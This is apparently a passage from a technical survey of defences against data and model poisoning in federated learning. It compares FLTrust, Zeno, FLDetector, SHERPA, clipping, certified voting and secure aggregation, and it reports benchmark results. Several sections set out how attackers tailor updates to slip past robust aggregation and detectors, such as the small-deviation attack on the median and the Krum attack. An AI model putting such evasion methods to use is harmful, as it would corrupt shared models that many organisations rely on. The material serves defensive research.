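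Zeno discards the b lowest-scoring updates in every round. It works with just one honest client, as long as b is at least the number of attackers. Any malicious update that survives must then score at least as well as some honest update. The drawbacks are that Zeno discards updates even when nobody attacks and that the server has to choose b in advance, whereas FLTrust doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers.

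In Xie and colleagues' tests with 20 clients, Zeno used only four trusted examples per round and trained better than plain averaging, the median and Krum when most clients were faulty. In theory, one example is enough, because their convergence bound doesn't depend on how noisy the test is. But the server must draw fresh, unbiased examples from the overall data after the updates arrive, so that attackers can't tailor updates to them. A fixed set of 100 examples that leaks to a client fails this condition. Their result for non-IID data also assumes that the server holds the entire training dataset, which is never true in federated learning.

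Accuracy-based rejection is simpler. For each client, the server builds the new model with and without that client's update, compares the two models' accuracy on a validation set, and rejects the updates that lower accuracy most. Some federations use the same comparison to set payments. Fang and colleagues proposed this defence in 2020, along with a version that uses loss, but Cao and colleagues report that the approach fails in many cases.

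One likely reason is that accuracy is a coarse measure. On 100 validation examples, it can only change in steps of one percentage point, and a single update among 100 often changes no predictions. Loss also changes with small shifts in the model's confidence. Zeno also has the advantage of testing each update separately, before averaging dilutes it. Neither method is well suited to catching backdoors, which don't show up on clean examples.

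### Checking clients against their own past

FLTrust and Zeno score clients afresh in every round, so a client can't build up trust and then exploit it. But a client that does slight damage in every round never acquires a bad record.

*FLDetector*, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues published in 2022, uses past updates to find attackers. An honest client trains on the same data every time, so its update should change mainly because the shared model has changed. The server can therefore predict it:

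predicted gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t − 1) + H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

Here gᵢ is the client's gradient and H is the server's estimate, from recent rounds, of how fast gradients change as the parameters move. If a client last sent a gradient of 2, H is 3 and the parameter has since moved by −0.1, the server expects 2 + 3 × (−0.1) = 1.7. The server averages its prediction error for each client over recent rounds and checks whether the clients fall into two clear groups. If they do, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training.

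This method treats the hospital with the rare disease more fairly, because its updates are unusual in the same way every round. It still isn't perfectly fair, since the server uses the same H for every client and H may fit an unusual client badly. The method will probably also have trouble detecting a client that trains faithfully on mislabelled data, because that client is as predictable as an honest one. A client that attacks only after a long honest period benefits for a few rounds, while the window still includes its earlier good behaviour. Restarting training undoes the damage, but the federation has to do the computation twice.

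Reputation systems keep a running score for each client and use it as a weight. A simple version sets

new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation + 0.1 × this round's score

If an attacker with a perfect reputation of 1 starts to score 0, its reputation is still 0.59 after five rounds and takes seven to fall below one half. An honest newcomer that starts at 0 also needs seven rounds to rise above one half. The server can make reputations fall faster than they rise, but then an honest client with unusual data may never recover from a few bad rounds. Reputation also works only if clients can't return under a new name.

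### SHERPA: comparing explanations

*SHERPA*, by Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, compares how clients' models reach their predictions. It uses SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature, such as a pixel, pushed a model towards each class. The server runs every client's model on the same few reference inputs and clusters the resulting explanations. Honest clients' explanations for the digit 3 should end up in the same cluster. If a client has swapped the labels 1 and 7, its explanation for 1 ends up among the other clients' explanations for 7.

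The server gives a client one point for each of its explanations that falls in a cluster of mixed classes, and excludes clients whose points reach the average. One advantage is that the server can show a client why it was excluded. But the published algorithm gives points to every client in a mixed cluster, including honest ones, so it is unclear how it would tell poisoners from honest clients when the poisoners swap the labels 1 and 7. The main tests used random relabelling, where the poisoners' explanations form their own cluster.

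With 20 clients, half of them poisoners, SHERPA classified 95% of clients correctly on handwritten digits and 87% on NSL-KDD, a set of network traffic records. On the traffic data, it wrongly flagged 24% of the honest clients as poisoners. The model's accuracy was still 95.3%, compared with 95.7% in a federation without poisoners, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed these errors.

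The number of reference inputs matters most when there are few classes. In a task with two classes, SHERPA classified 56% of clients correctly with one reference input and 94% with five. With ten digit classes, it classified 92% correctly with just one. Sandeepa and colleagues say the server can use random values or zeros as reference inputs if it has no trustworthy data, but they give no results for this.

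The tests of SHERPA included clients that paused for two rounds between attacks. These clients did less damage than constant attackers, and SHERPA removed both kinds. The algorithm keeps a running total of each client's points but excludes clients based only on the current round's points, so earlier good behaviour does not protect a client from exclusion. All the tested attacks changed labels. A more capable attacker that knew the reference inputs could try to train its model to give normal explanations on those inputs.

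### FL-OA: outsourcing the audit

A server that can't collect a root dataset could rely on another organisation that has one. In *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the server forwards all updates to an outside auditor, which scores and rescales them much as FLTrust does and sends them back. The auditor calculates the cosine similarity from only 30% of each update's parameters, choosing those that are largest or furthest from the median across devices. FL-OA also changes how devices train, to make honest updates on non-IID data more alike.

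When half of 100 devices sent random noise, FL-OA reached 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with IID data, compared with 49.9% for FLTrust. With strongly non-IID data, FL-OA fell to 63.0%, slightly below the 63.5% of FLgym, another recent defence. FLgym is designed to restore weight to honest devices that it has wrongly filtered out. When 70% of the devices instead reversed the signs of half the parameters in their updates, FL-OA reached 61.0% on strongly non-IID data, compared with 15.7% for plain averaging.

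Much of FL-OA's lead comes from its new training method. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photos with 100 classes, its accuracy was 55.5% without an attack, compared with 38.1% for FLTrust. Zhang and colleagues warn that raw accuracy is therefore not a fair way to compare the defences. In an attack on CIFAR-100, removing the training changes lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, while auditing all the parameters instead of 30% lowered it by about four.

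The audit also excludes honest devices. In tests on strongly non-IID data with no attackers, it removed those whose updates deviated from the majority. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 79.6% for plain averaging. When each device held only two of the ten classes, FL-OA's accuracy fell below 60% even without an attack.

Outsourcing moves the problem of trust to the auditor, which could collude with some devices to raise their scores or lower their rivals'. Zhang and colleagues suggest averaging scores from several independent auditors. The auditor also sees each device's update, which may reveal private data. Sending the updates back and forth lengthened a round from 4.1 to 7.5 minutes. The tests don't cover delayed attacks, because the malicious devices behaved the same way throughout training.

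### GuardFed: protecting accuracy and group fairness

An attacker may also want the model to treat groups of people differently. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who swap the values of a sensitive attribute in their training data, such as male and female, and also distort their updates to lower accuracy. In the split version of the attack, some malicious clients swap the values and the rest distort their updates.

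GuardFed's server starts with clean data equal to 1% of the training set and generates synthetic records that add another 4%. It trains a reference model on this data, weighting the records so that the sensitive attribute and the outcome are unrelated. Each client then gets the score

trust(i) = max(0, cosine of gᵢ and the reference update) × e^(−τ · gapᵢ)

The gap measures how unequally the client's model treats two groups. Among people whose true label is positive, it is the difference between the groups in the share that the model labels positive. The server averages only the updates whose trust exceeds a threshold.

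The table shows results on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with non-IID data and attackers making up 20% of clients. FairGuard is an earlier defence against attacks on fairness.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Gap, no attack | Accuracy, split attack | Gap, split attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 65.7% | 0.194 | 65.3% | 0.258 |
| FLTrust | 64.6% | 0.200 | 63.2% | 0.217 |
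| FLTrust with FairGuard | 64.2% | 0.167 | 63.7% | 0.239 |
| GuardFed | 66.1% | 0.047 | 65.8% | 0.055 |

GuardFed has by far the smallest gap, but most of that advantage is present even without an attack, so its success comes partly from training a fairer model. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the plain median did almost as well under the same attack, with a gap of 0.018 compared with 0.015 for GuardFed.

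On Adult, increasing the server's data from 4% to 10% of the training set reduced the gap under attack from about 0.07 to 0.01. Synthetic records do less to reduce bias, because they copy the patterns in the original 1%, including any under-representation of a group. The setting τ, which controls how heavily the server penalises unfairness, must also be chosen carefully. At τ = 50, a client with a perfectly aligned update and a gap of only 0.05 gets a trust score of 0.08, and the model broke down completely under attack.

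GuardFed's accuracy varied by less than 1.5 percentage points as the share of attackers rose from 0% to 50%. Like FLTrust, it scores each round separately, so a client can't build up trust and then use it in a later attack. Li and colleagues don't report tests with a biased server dataset, or with attackers who know the dataset and design their updates to look fair on it.

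## Limits on each client's influence, and defences when updates are hidden

The defences so far depend on identifying which updates to trust. A server can instead limit how far any client can move the model in one round. It then doesn't need to know which clients are malicious, but they can still do harm within the limit.

### Clipping and noise

The server chooses a maximum length M and shortens every longer update to that length, keeping its direction:

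clip(Δₖ) = Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)

It then averages the n clipped updates and may add random noise z:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/n) Σₖ clip(Δₖ) + z

In the earlier example, four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and an attacker sends −10. With M = 1.5, the server shortens −10 to −1.5, and the average is 0.56. The parameter now moves in the right direction, but only about half as far as the honest average of 1.075 would move it.

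In each round, one client can shift the average by at most M/n, and f attackers can shift it by at most fM/n. Every client gets equal weight because clients could lie about the size of their datasets.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker, one of 30 clients in every round, wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Without a defence, it could multiply its update by 30 and replace the shared model with its own backdoored version. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of M = 3 contained the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even though the attacker knew M and trained its update to stay within that limit. Clipping at M = 5 failed to contain the attack, though adding a little noise helped.

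More noise can provide differential privacy, a guarantee that one client's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about e^ε. A small ε protects against poisoning as well as snooping, but it requires a lot of noise. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping reduced a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, and adding a little noise reduced it to 14%. When each client added enough noise to its own update to guarantee ε = 2.5, the backdoor's success rate fell to 10%, but accuracy on the main task fell to 67%.

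Clipping limits each round separately, so an attacker's influence can add up over many rounds. With M = 1 and ten clients, one attacker can move the model by 0.1 per round, or by 10 over 100 rounds. Honest updates undo this movement only if they conflict with it, which they rarely do because few honest clients hold data that contains the attacker's trigger.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared one-off and repeated attacks by 10% of clients on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each backdoor worked. The optimised trigger is a pattern that the attacker adjusts to exploit weaknesses in the current model.

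| Attack | Plain averaging | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| One round, scaled-up updates | 99.4% | 0% |
| 300 rounds, fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| 300 rounds, optimised trigger | 100% | 100% |

FLAME, a defence that filters updates before clipping them and adding noise, did worse against the fixed trigger than no defence. With FLAME, the backdoor worked 84.2% of the time, probably because only 4% of the updates it removed were malicious.

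More noise can stop a patient attacker, but it also makes the model perform worse. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) simulated ten oilfield sites that train a model to recognise 14 kinds of network attack. Two sites taught it to classify any attack carrying a trigger as normal traffic. The table gives the success rate of this backdoor and the model's F1 score when no site tries to plant it. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It is averaged here over all classes, and a perfect model scores 1. In the last three rows, the server also uses an update that it computes on clean data to limit the change to each parameter.

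| Defence | F1 without attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 0.708 | 100% |
| Clipping | 0.697 | 99% |
| Clipping and noise | 0.696 | 99% |
| Clipping, noise and parameter limits | 0.689 | 41% |
| The same with twice the noise | 0.680 | 15% |
| The same with four times the noise | 0.615 | 9% |

Even in the last row, ε is about 17, so the guarantee allows one site to change some probabilities by a factor of 24 million. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore call the noise a heuristic, not differential privacy. The trimmed mean did better than any of these combinations, with a backdoor success rate of 5% and an F1 of 0.690, but the server must see every update to use it.

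A tight limit also shuts out many updates from unusual clients. In one test, the server rejected every update more than 1.5 times as long as its own. It accepted 82% of updates from the most typical third of clients but only 34% from the least typical third. Raising the limit to 3.5 times let in more than 99% from both groups, but it also let attackers send longer updates.

### Voting among separately trained models

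Clipping limits the change to the model's parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular prediction is safe. Certified defences aim to prove that a prediction would stay the same whatever a limited number of malicious clients did.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, do this by training many models, each on a different group of k clients, and letting the models vote. Write C(n, k) for the number of possible groups of k among n clients. If m clients are malicious, C(n − m, k) groups contain none of them. In the worst case, every other model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, so each one reduces the winner's lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe if

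winner's votes − runner-up's votes > 2 × [C(n, k) − C(n − m, k)]

One of their experiments used phone sensor data from 30 people to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. They trained a model for every pair of people, 435 in all. Suppose that 350 models predict "walking", 60 predict "sitting" and 25 predict something else. Five malicious clients belong to 435 − C(25, 2) = 135 of the pairs. If all 135 models switch from walking to sitting, walking still wins by 215 votes to 195. Six malicious clients belong to 159 pairs, and sitting could then win by 219 to 191. This prediction can therefore tolerate five malicious clients, while a unanimous vote could tolerate at most eight.

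With 1,000 clients in groups of ten, there are too many possible groups to train a model for each. Cao, Jia and Gong trained models for 500 randomly chosen groups on handwritten digits and estimated the vote shares with 99.9% confidence. For 88% of the test images, they could certify that the prediction was correct and would stay correct with 20 malicious clients, but with 61 malicious clients they could not certify any image.

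The guarantee covers any behaviour by the malicious clients, including backdoors, and no method can give a stronger one without assumptions about how the models are trained. However, the server has to train hundreds of models, and each is less accurate because it learns from only a few clients. Larger groups produce better models but are more likely to include an attacker. Voting also works poorly for rare data. If only one of 30 hospitals treats a disease, only 29 of the 435 models are trained on cases of it, and the rest outvote them.

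### Smoothing the parameters

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gets a certificate from a single training run. In each round, the server clips the whole model, not the individual updates, to a maximum length ρ and adds Gaussian noise of size σ to every parameter. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and chooses the label they predict most often. If poisoning has moved the model only slightly, the noisy copies of the poisoned and clean models are similar enough that this label stays the same.

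The certificate is a radius. The prediction is safe if the attackers changed each poisoned training example by less than this radius. For R identical attackers,

radius = (σ / (R·a·L)) · √( −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²) / (2K) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two labels, corrected for sampling error. L measures how strongly a change in the data affects the gradient. The attackers' strength, a, is the product of each attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which it scales up its update, its number of training steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its data.

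Doubling the number of attackers halves the radius. More noise increases the radius directly, but also makes the model less accurate and narrows the margin of the vote. Each clean round after the attack multiplies K by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −ρ/σ and ρ/σ. If ρ/σ = 2, that probability is 0.954, and 100 clean rounds increase the radius about tenfold. At ρ/σ = 5, it is so close to 1 that clean rounds barely increase the radius.

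This certificate is much narrower than the one from voting. It assumes that all attackers act once, in the same round, by training on altered data and scaling up the result. The loss must also be bowl-shaped, so Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a simple model without hidden layers. For general neural networks, nobody knows how to compute L efficiently.

### What secure aggregation hides

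Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, which hinders clipping, Krum, FLTrust and most contribution scores. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on secret random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose one client's update is 0.9, the other's is −10 and the secret number is 37. The server receives 37.9 and −47. It can add them to get the correct sum, −9.1, but it can't tell that one client sent a normal update and the other an extreme one.

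Clients have good reason to want their updates hidden. In the oilfield simulation, a server that saw the updates could largely infer the mix of network attack types each site had experienced. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true mix.

Some defences still work when the server sees only sums of clients' updates. CRFL clips the combined model and adds noise to it, and the voting method needs only one combined model per group. But the server can't clip individual updates because it can't see them, and it can't rely on a malicious client to clip its own.

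### Proving that an update is small

A client can instead prove that its hidden update obeys a limit. In *RoFL* (2021), it does so with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. For each parameter change x, the client picks a secret random number r and sends

c = gˣhʳ

where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group. The commitment c reveals nothing about x, but the client can't later pretend that it contained a different value. Multiplying commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so a server can check them against the total from secure aggregation.

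The client then adds a range proof, which shows that a committed value lies between two limits without revealing the value. To limit the length of the whole update, the client also commits to the square of each change and proves that the squares add up to less than M². One combined proof for ℓ parameters with b-bit ranges takes 2(log₂ b + log₂ ℓ) + 4 group elements, or only about 54 for a million parameters and 32-bit ranges. But the client must still send at least one commitment per parameter, so the total upload grows with the size of the model.

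EIFFeL, a related system, splits each update into secret shares and has the other clients help check it. Both systems can enforce more complicated rules than a length limit. But if the rule is only a length limit, small malicious updates pass as easily as they do with ordinary clipping.

### Splitting updates between two servers

PVBRF-ID also checks an update's direction. Each site splits its update u into two parts, s₁ and s₂ = u − s₁, where s₁ is random, and sends one part to each of two servers. Neither part alone reveals anything about u. The servers also compute a reference update r on a small clean dataset, as in FLTrust. Through a joint calculation, they learn only whether u is at most 3.5 times as long as r and points in a similar enough direction. They add up the updates that pass.

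If three of ten sites are malicious and all ten updates pass, the attackers can shift the average by up to 3 × 3.5 / 10 = 1.05 times the length of r. That could cancel a typical round of training. Clipping the accepted updates to the length of r reduces the maximum shift to 0.3 times that length.

Aljumaily and colleagues tested three attackers that knew the defence's rules and kept their updates just within them. F1 was 0.571 without clipping and 0.641 with it, compared with 0.046 for plain averaging. Multi-Krum, which requires access to every update, scored 0.693, but the attack was designed against PVBRF-ID, not Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum also accepted only 41% of updates from the least typical third of sites, even when nobody attacked.

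The clean dataset was essential. When the servers instead used the previous round's combined update as the reference, two attackers steered it towards their own updates. The servers then rejected 85% of honest updates, and F1 fell to 0.012.

The protocol needs about 19 times as much communication as FedAvg. That figure is partly an estimate, because the researchers simulated some of the cryptography, including the final comparison and the range proofs. Privacy depends on the two servers not colluding, since together they can reconstruct every update.

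Even when servers don't collude, a badly designed calculation between them can leak updates. ShieldFL, an earlier scheme, was meant to provide both privacy and protection against poisoning. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) showed that one of ShieldFL's two servers can learn far more than intended.

In ShieldFL, the first server holds the clients' encrypted gradients. To compare a client's gradient a with a baseline b, such as the previous round's combined gradient, it adds the same random noise r to both. The second server then decrypts a + r and b + r. If the results are 53 and 52, it can't recover either original number, but it can calculate that a − b = 1. Because b is the same for every client, the second server learns the exact differences between clients' gradients. Every client receives the combined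 gradient as part of training, so one dishonest client could pass b to the second server, which could then recover every client's gradient.

Wu and colleagues argue that using separate noise for a and b would stop the leak but make the similarity score wrong. This argument is not convincing. With noise r and s, the second server would compute

(a + r)(b + s) = ab + as + br + rs

The first server knows r and s and holds encrypted copies of a and b, so it should be able to subtract the last three terms without decrypting anything. Their own repair uses a more powerful kind of encryption. The first server multiplies the encrypted gradients and adds fresh noise to the products, so the second server never sees a masked gradient. This also cuts the number of exchanges between the servers from four to two. A malicious server could still falsify the results.

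### Testing overlapping groups

FedGT looks for malicious clients without using proofs or a second server. It borrows an idea from medical testing, where a laboratory can find one infected person by testing mixed samples. The server puts clients into overlapping groups, and each group uses secure aggregation. The server then tests each group's combined model on a validation set and works out which clients, if malicious, would best explain the bad results.

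Suppose five clients form three groups: A, C and D; B, D and E; and A, D and E. If only the first group's model is bad, C is the likely culprit, because A and D also belong to groups whose models are good. If there is only one attacker, each client would cause a different pattern of bad models. With two attackers, the pattern can be ambiguous, because all three models are bad whether D alone is malicious or A and B both are.

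The choice of groups also determines how private the updates are. The three group sums don't reveal any single update. But if the server also had the sum for all five clients, it could add the first two group sums and subtract the total to get D's update. FedGT therefore uses groups for which no combination of the tested sums isolates one client.

Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, repeated the tests in every round with different groups. They also combined FedGT's groups with Quality Inference (QI), a simple points system. When QI compares two groups, it gives a point to each member of the group that improved the model more and takes a point from each member of the other. It also takes a point from each member of a group that fails to improve the model. An honest client can lose points because of an attacker in its group, but this should average out over time as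 the groups change.

The simulation had 15 clients, five of which shifted all their labels by one class. The table gives each method's F1 score for identifying the attackers. ISIC2019 is a set of skin lesion images. The last column gives the scores for a simple comparison of each client's model with the combined one, which requires the server to see individual updates.

| Data | FedGT, one round | FedGT, all rounds | QI with groups, all rounds | Cosine similarity |
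|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| ISIC2019, non-IID | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

QI with groups did best on non-IID data, although it had no access to individual updates. Its results on non-IID CIFAR-10 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

The same points can serve as contribution scores. To test this, Xhemrishi and colleagues added label noise to the clients' data, from about 6% of labels for the best client to 94% for the worst. They then measured the correlation between each method's ranking of the clients and the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. On non-IID CIFAR-10, QI with groups reached 0.79, compared with 0.61 for leave-one-out scores, which require access to individual updates, and 0.43 for FedGT. On ISIC2019, the figures were 0.68, 0.58 and 0.30. Leave-one-out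 was better only on IID data, at nearly 1.00 compared with 0.94.

These results are encouraging for federations that want both privacy and payments, but the test was fairly easy. Clients differed in how many of their labels were wrong, which is simpler to measure than the value of rare but correct data, and none tried to manipulate its score. Repeated testing may also weaken privacy, because a client's model barely changes between rounds late in training, so the server can combine group sums from several rounds almost as if they came from a single round. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave open how to choose groups that prevent this.

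## How poisoning defences are tested, and what the tests leave out

Researchers usually test a defence in simulation. They divide a public dataset among simulated clients, make some of them attack, and measure how well the finished model works. The same defence can look excellent in one test and useless in another, depending on how the simulation is set up.

### What the tests measure

The most common measure is test accuracy, the share of examples held back from training that the model classifies correctly. The damage from an untargeted attack is the accuracy without the attack minus the accuracy under it. This figure depends on when researchers measure accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the highest accuracy reached in any round, while *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) uses the average over the last tenth of the rounds. If a model reaches 80% accuracy and an attack then ruins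 it, the first method may show no damage.

Backdoors need a separate measure because, as *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (2023) notes, they often don't show up in normal testing. This measure is the success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Researchers can calculate it because they planted the trigger, but the operator of a real server doesn't know which trigger to look for. The success rate can also rise and fall during training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, retested published attacks under more realistic conditions and found many unstable. They recommend reporting how steady an attack is over time and how much it harms ordinary accuracy, as well as its success in the final round.

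Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, combine accuracy and backdoor success into one number:

robustness = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − backdoor success rate

A perfect defence scores 2, and the best ones tested reached about 1.75. The score can be misleading because it adds together accuracy and resistance to backdoors. A model that keeps its full accuracy but has a backdoor that works half the time scores 1.5, the same as a model that has no working backdoor but has lost half its accuracy.

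Researchers also count the mistakes made by defences that remove clients. Suppose one of ten organisations is malicious, and the server removes it along with one honest member. Recall, the share of attackers caught, is 100%. Precision, the share of removed clients that were attackers, is 50%. The false positive rate, the share of honest clients removed, is one in nine, or 11%. Accuracy alone may not reveal such mistakes, as SHERPA's tests showed.

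Overall accuracy also hides harm to particular clients. If a rare disease makes up 2% of the test cases, a model that misses every one of them can still be 98% accurate. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual clients.

The last common measure is the computing resources a defence needs. In Zhang and colleagues' timings on handwritten digits, simple rules such as Krum and the median took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, which is probably acceptable because averaging is so fast. FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long. DeepSight, which runs clients' models on up to 20,000 random inputs to infer what data they trained on, took 1.7 million times as long. Storage can be a problem too. FedRecover repairs a poisoned model using every update that clients sent during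 training, and Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB to store these for a small digit-recognition model.

### How the set-up changes the verdict

A typical test uses small images and 50 to 100 clients, of which 20% are attackers, and every client takes part in every round. About 30% of the papers in Khan and colleagues' survey relied on MNIST alone, and about half used IID data. Only 24% simulated a cross-device federation.

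MNIST is so easy that a model may learn it well despite an attack. When Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with FedAvg and 20% of clients attacking, accuracy fell by no more than about two percentage points on MNIST but by up to 50 on CIFAR-10. FLDetector, the defence that predicts each client's next update, made no mistakes on MNIST. It missed every attacker on FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting and honest updates differ more.

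How researchers create non-IID data also matters. One popular method divides clients into as many groups as there are classes and gives each group extra examples of one class. It distributes the examples at random within each group, so every client's dataset is similar to many others. The other popular method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. Clients then differ in how much data they have and in which classes they lack. Khan and colleagues show that this is closer to real federated datasets.

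The two methods of dividing data among clients were compared on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with the trimmed mean as the defence. At the most extreme settings tested, an attack reduced accuracy from 84% to 75% with grouped clients, but from 86% to 59% with the Dirichlet split. The original tests of FLTrust and FLDetector used the grouped method, so they may overstate how well these defences work on non-IID data.

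Some experimental choices make defences look worse than they are. About 40% of the surveyed papers trained with FedSGD, in which each client computes one gradient per round. Training this way is slow, which gives attackers more rounds to do damage. In an earlier study that ran FedSGD on MNIST for 2,000 rounds, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg and reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy to 96%. They found FedRecover unnecessary in this case, because the server could discard the poisoned model and retrain with the honest clients using the same amount of communication.

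### Attackers who know the defence

About 40% of the surveyed papers used crude attacks, such as sending random noise or reversing the sign of every number in an update. A defence that stops these may still fail against an attacker who designs updates to get past it. Security researchers therefore usually assume that attackers know how a defence works. This is sensible for a consortium, because its members will probably have agreed on the aggregation rule themselves.

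Three papers did most to establish tailored attacks. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that attackers could beat robust rules with small changes. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and all send

μ − zσ

Suppose ten of 50 clients are attackers who all propose the same value. If 16 of the 40 honest clients propose lower values, those 16 and the attackers form a majority of 26, and the median equals the attackers' value. If honest values follow a bell curve, 40% of them lie more than 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the attackers set their value z = 0.25 standard deviations below it. With 24 attackers, only two of the 26 honest clients need to propose lower values, and z can rise to 1.43. In both cases, the attackers can push in a harmful direction every round while staying well within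 the normal range.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) tailors attacks to particular aggregation rules. Against Krum, the attackers estimate whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, then move it the other way by an amount λ. They run Krum on their own updates to find a λ at which Krum would choose the malicious update. If they can't find one, they add more malicious updates close to the first, which improves its score because Krum favours updates with near neighbours.

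In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr looked for the largest harmful change that a defence would accept in each round. For attackers who don't know the defence, they proposed keeping the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. If honest updates scatter in unrelated directions around their average, this limit lets an attacker stray about as far from the average as an honest client does. When the server averages the updates, the honest deviations largely cancel, but the attackers' deviations add up because they all point the same way. Non-IID data gives attackers more room. In the Fashion-MNIST test with the Dirichlet split, the 2021 attack reduced accuracy to 51%, compared with 59% for the 2020 attack.

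Khan and colleagues used the same approach against FLDetector. Each attacker calculates the update the server will predict for it and adds a harmful change about as large as a typical prediction error. The attack worked to some extent in all but one of the combinations of dataset, training method and attacker share they tried. On FEMNIST, FLDetector again caught no attackers, and in other cases it also removed honest clients.

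Crude attacks still belong in a test, because a sophisticated attack with the wrong settings can be very weak. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, average accuracy across all the defences was 71% without an attack, 50% when attackers sent random noise and 70% under the 2019 attack. The formula for z had produced changes too small to matter on that dataset, and they conclude that attackers would need to adjust z by hand.

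### A benchmark of 17 defences

Defences are difficult to compare across papers because each paper uses a different set-up. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in the same simulation, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, two training methods, and both IID and Dirichlet data, for 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks were untargeted and seven were targeted, mostly backdoors.

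The table shows averages for some of the defences. The MNIST columns are for FedSGD, and the CIFAR-10 columns average over both training methods and both kinds of data. DnC, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside their attack, finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops the updates that lie furthest along it.

| Defence | MNIST accuracy, untargeted attacks, IID | MNIST accuracy, untargeted attacks, non-IID | CIFAR-10 accuracy, untargeted attacks | CIFAR-10 success rate of targeted attacks |
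|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71% | 47% | 57% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% | 62% | 62% |
| Median | 92% | 52% | 69% | 55% |
| Multi-Krum | 70% | 46% | 65% | 9% |
| FLTrust | 95% | 88% | 72% | 46% |
| DnC | 95% | 66% | 70% | 18% |
| FLAME | 94% | 55% | 67% | 18% |

No defence did best against both kinds of attack. FLTrust was the strongest against untargeted attacks, but it let through almost half of the targeted ones on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum was the strongest against targeted attacks but weak against untargeted ones. If a paper tests only one kind of attack, the choice of attack can determine which of these defences it recommends.

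FLTrust was also the only defence that worked well when the digit data was non-IID across clients. The test favoured it because the server's clean examples had the same distribution as the clients' combined data, and FLTrust is weaker when those examples are biased.

When the share of attackers rose from 10% to 48% on MNIST, accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but by only about one point with FLTrust and DnC. Some defences were also hard to transfer to new data. FoolsGold, for example, crashed on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't suit that dataset.

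These averages can hide a defence's worst failures. A real attacker would choose the attack that works best against the defence in use, so the lowest accuracy under any attack is usually more informative than the average. Defences can also rank differently on the two measures. In the worst-case tests by Allouah and colleagues, bucketing greatly improved Krum's accuracy on non-IID digits, but in Zhang and colleagues' averages for FedSGD, Krum reached 46% without bucketing and 26% with it. The two tests also differed in their attacks and data, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from averaging.

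### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker in a cross-device federation to poison the data on up to 0.1% of devices, or to take full control of up to 0.01%, which are far smaller shares than most tests use. They estimate that buying a phone to compromise costs about $25. For an app with a billion installations, controlling 0.01% of devices would therefore cost $2.5 million, and controlling 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to keep its software hidden and up to date, and with that much access, it could make more money by stealing passwords.

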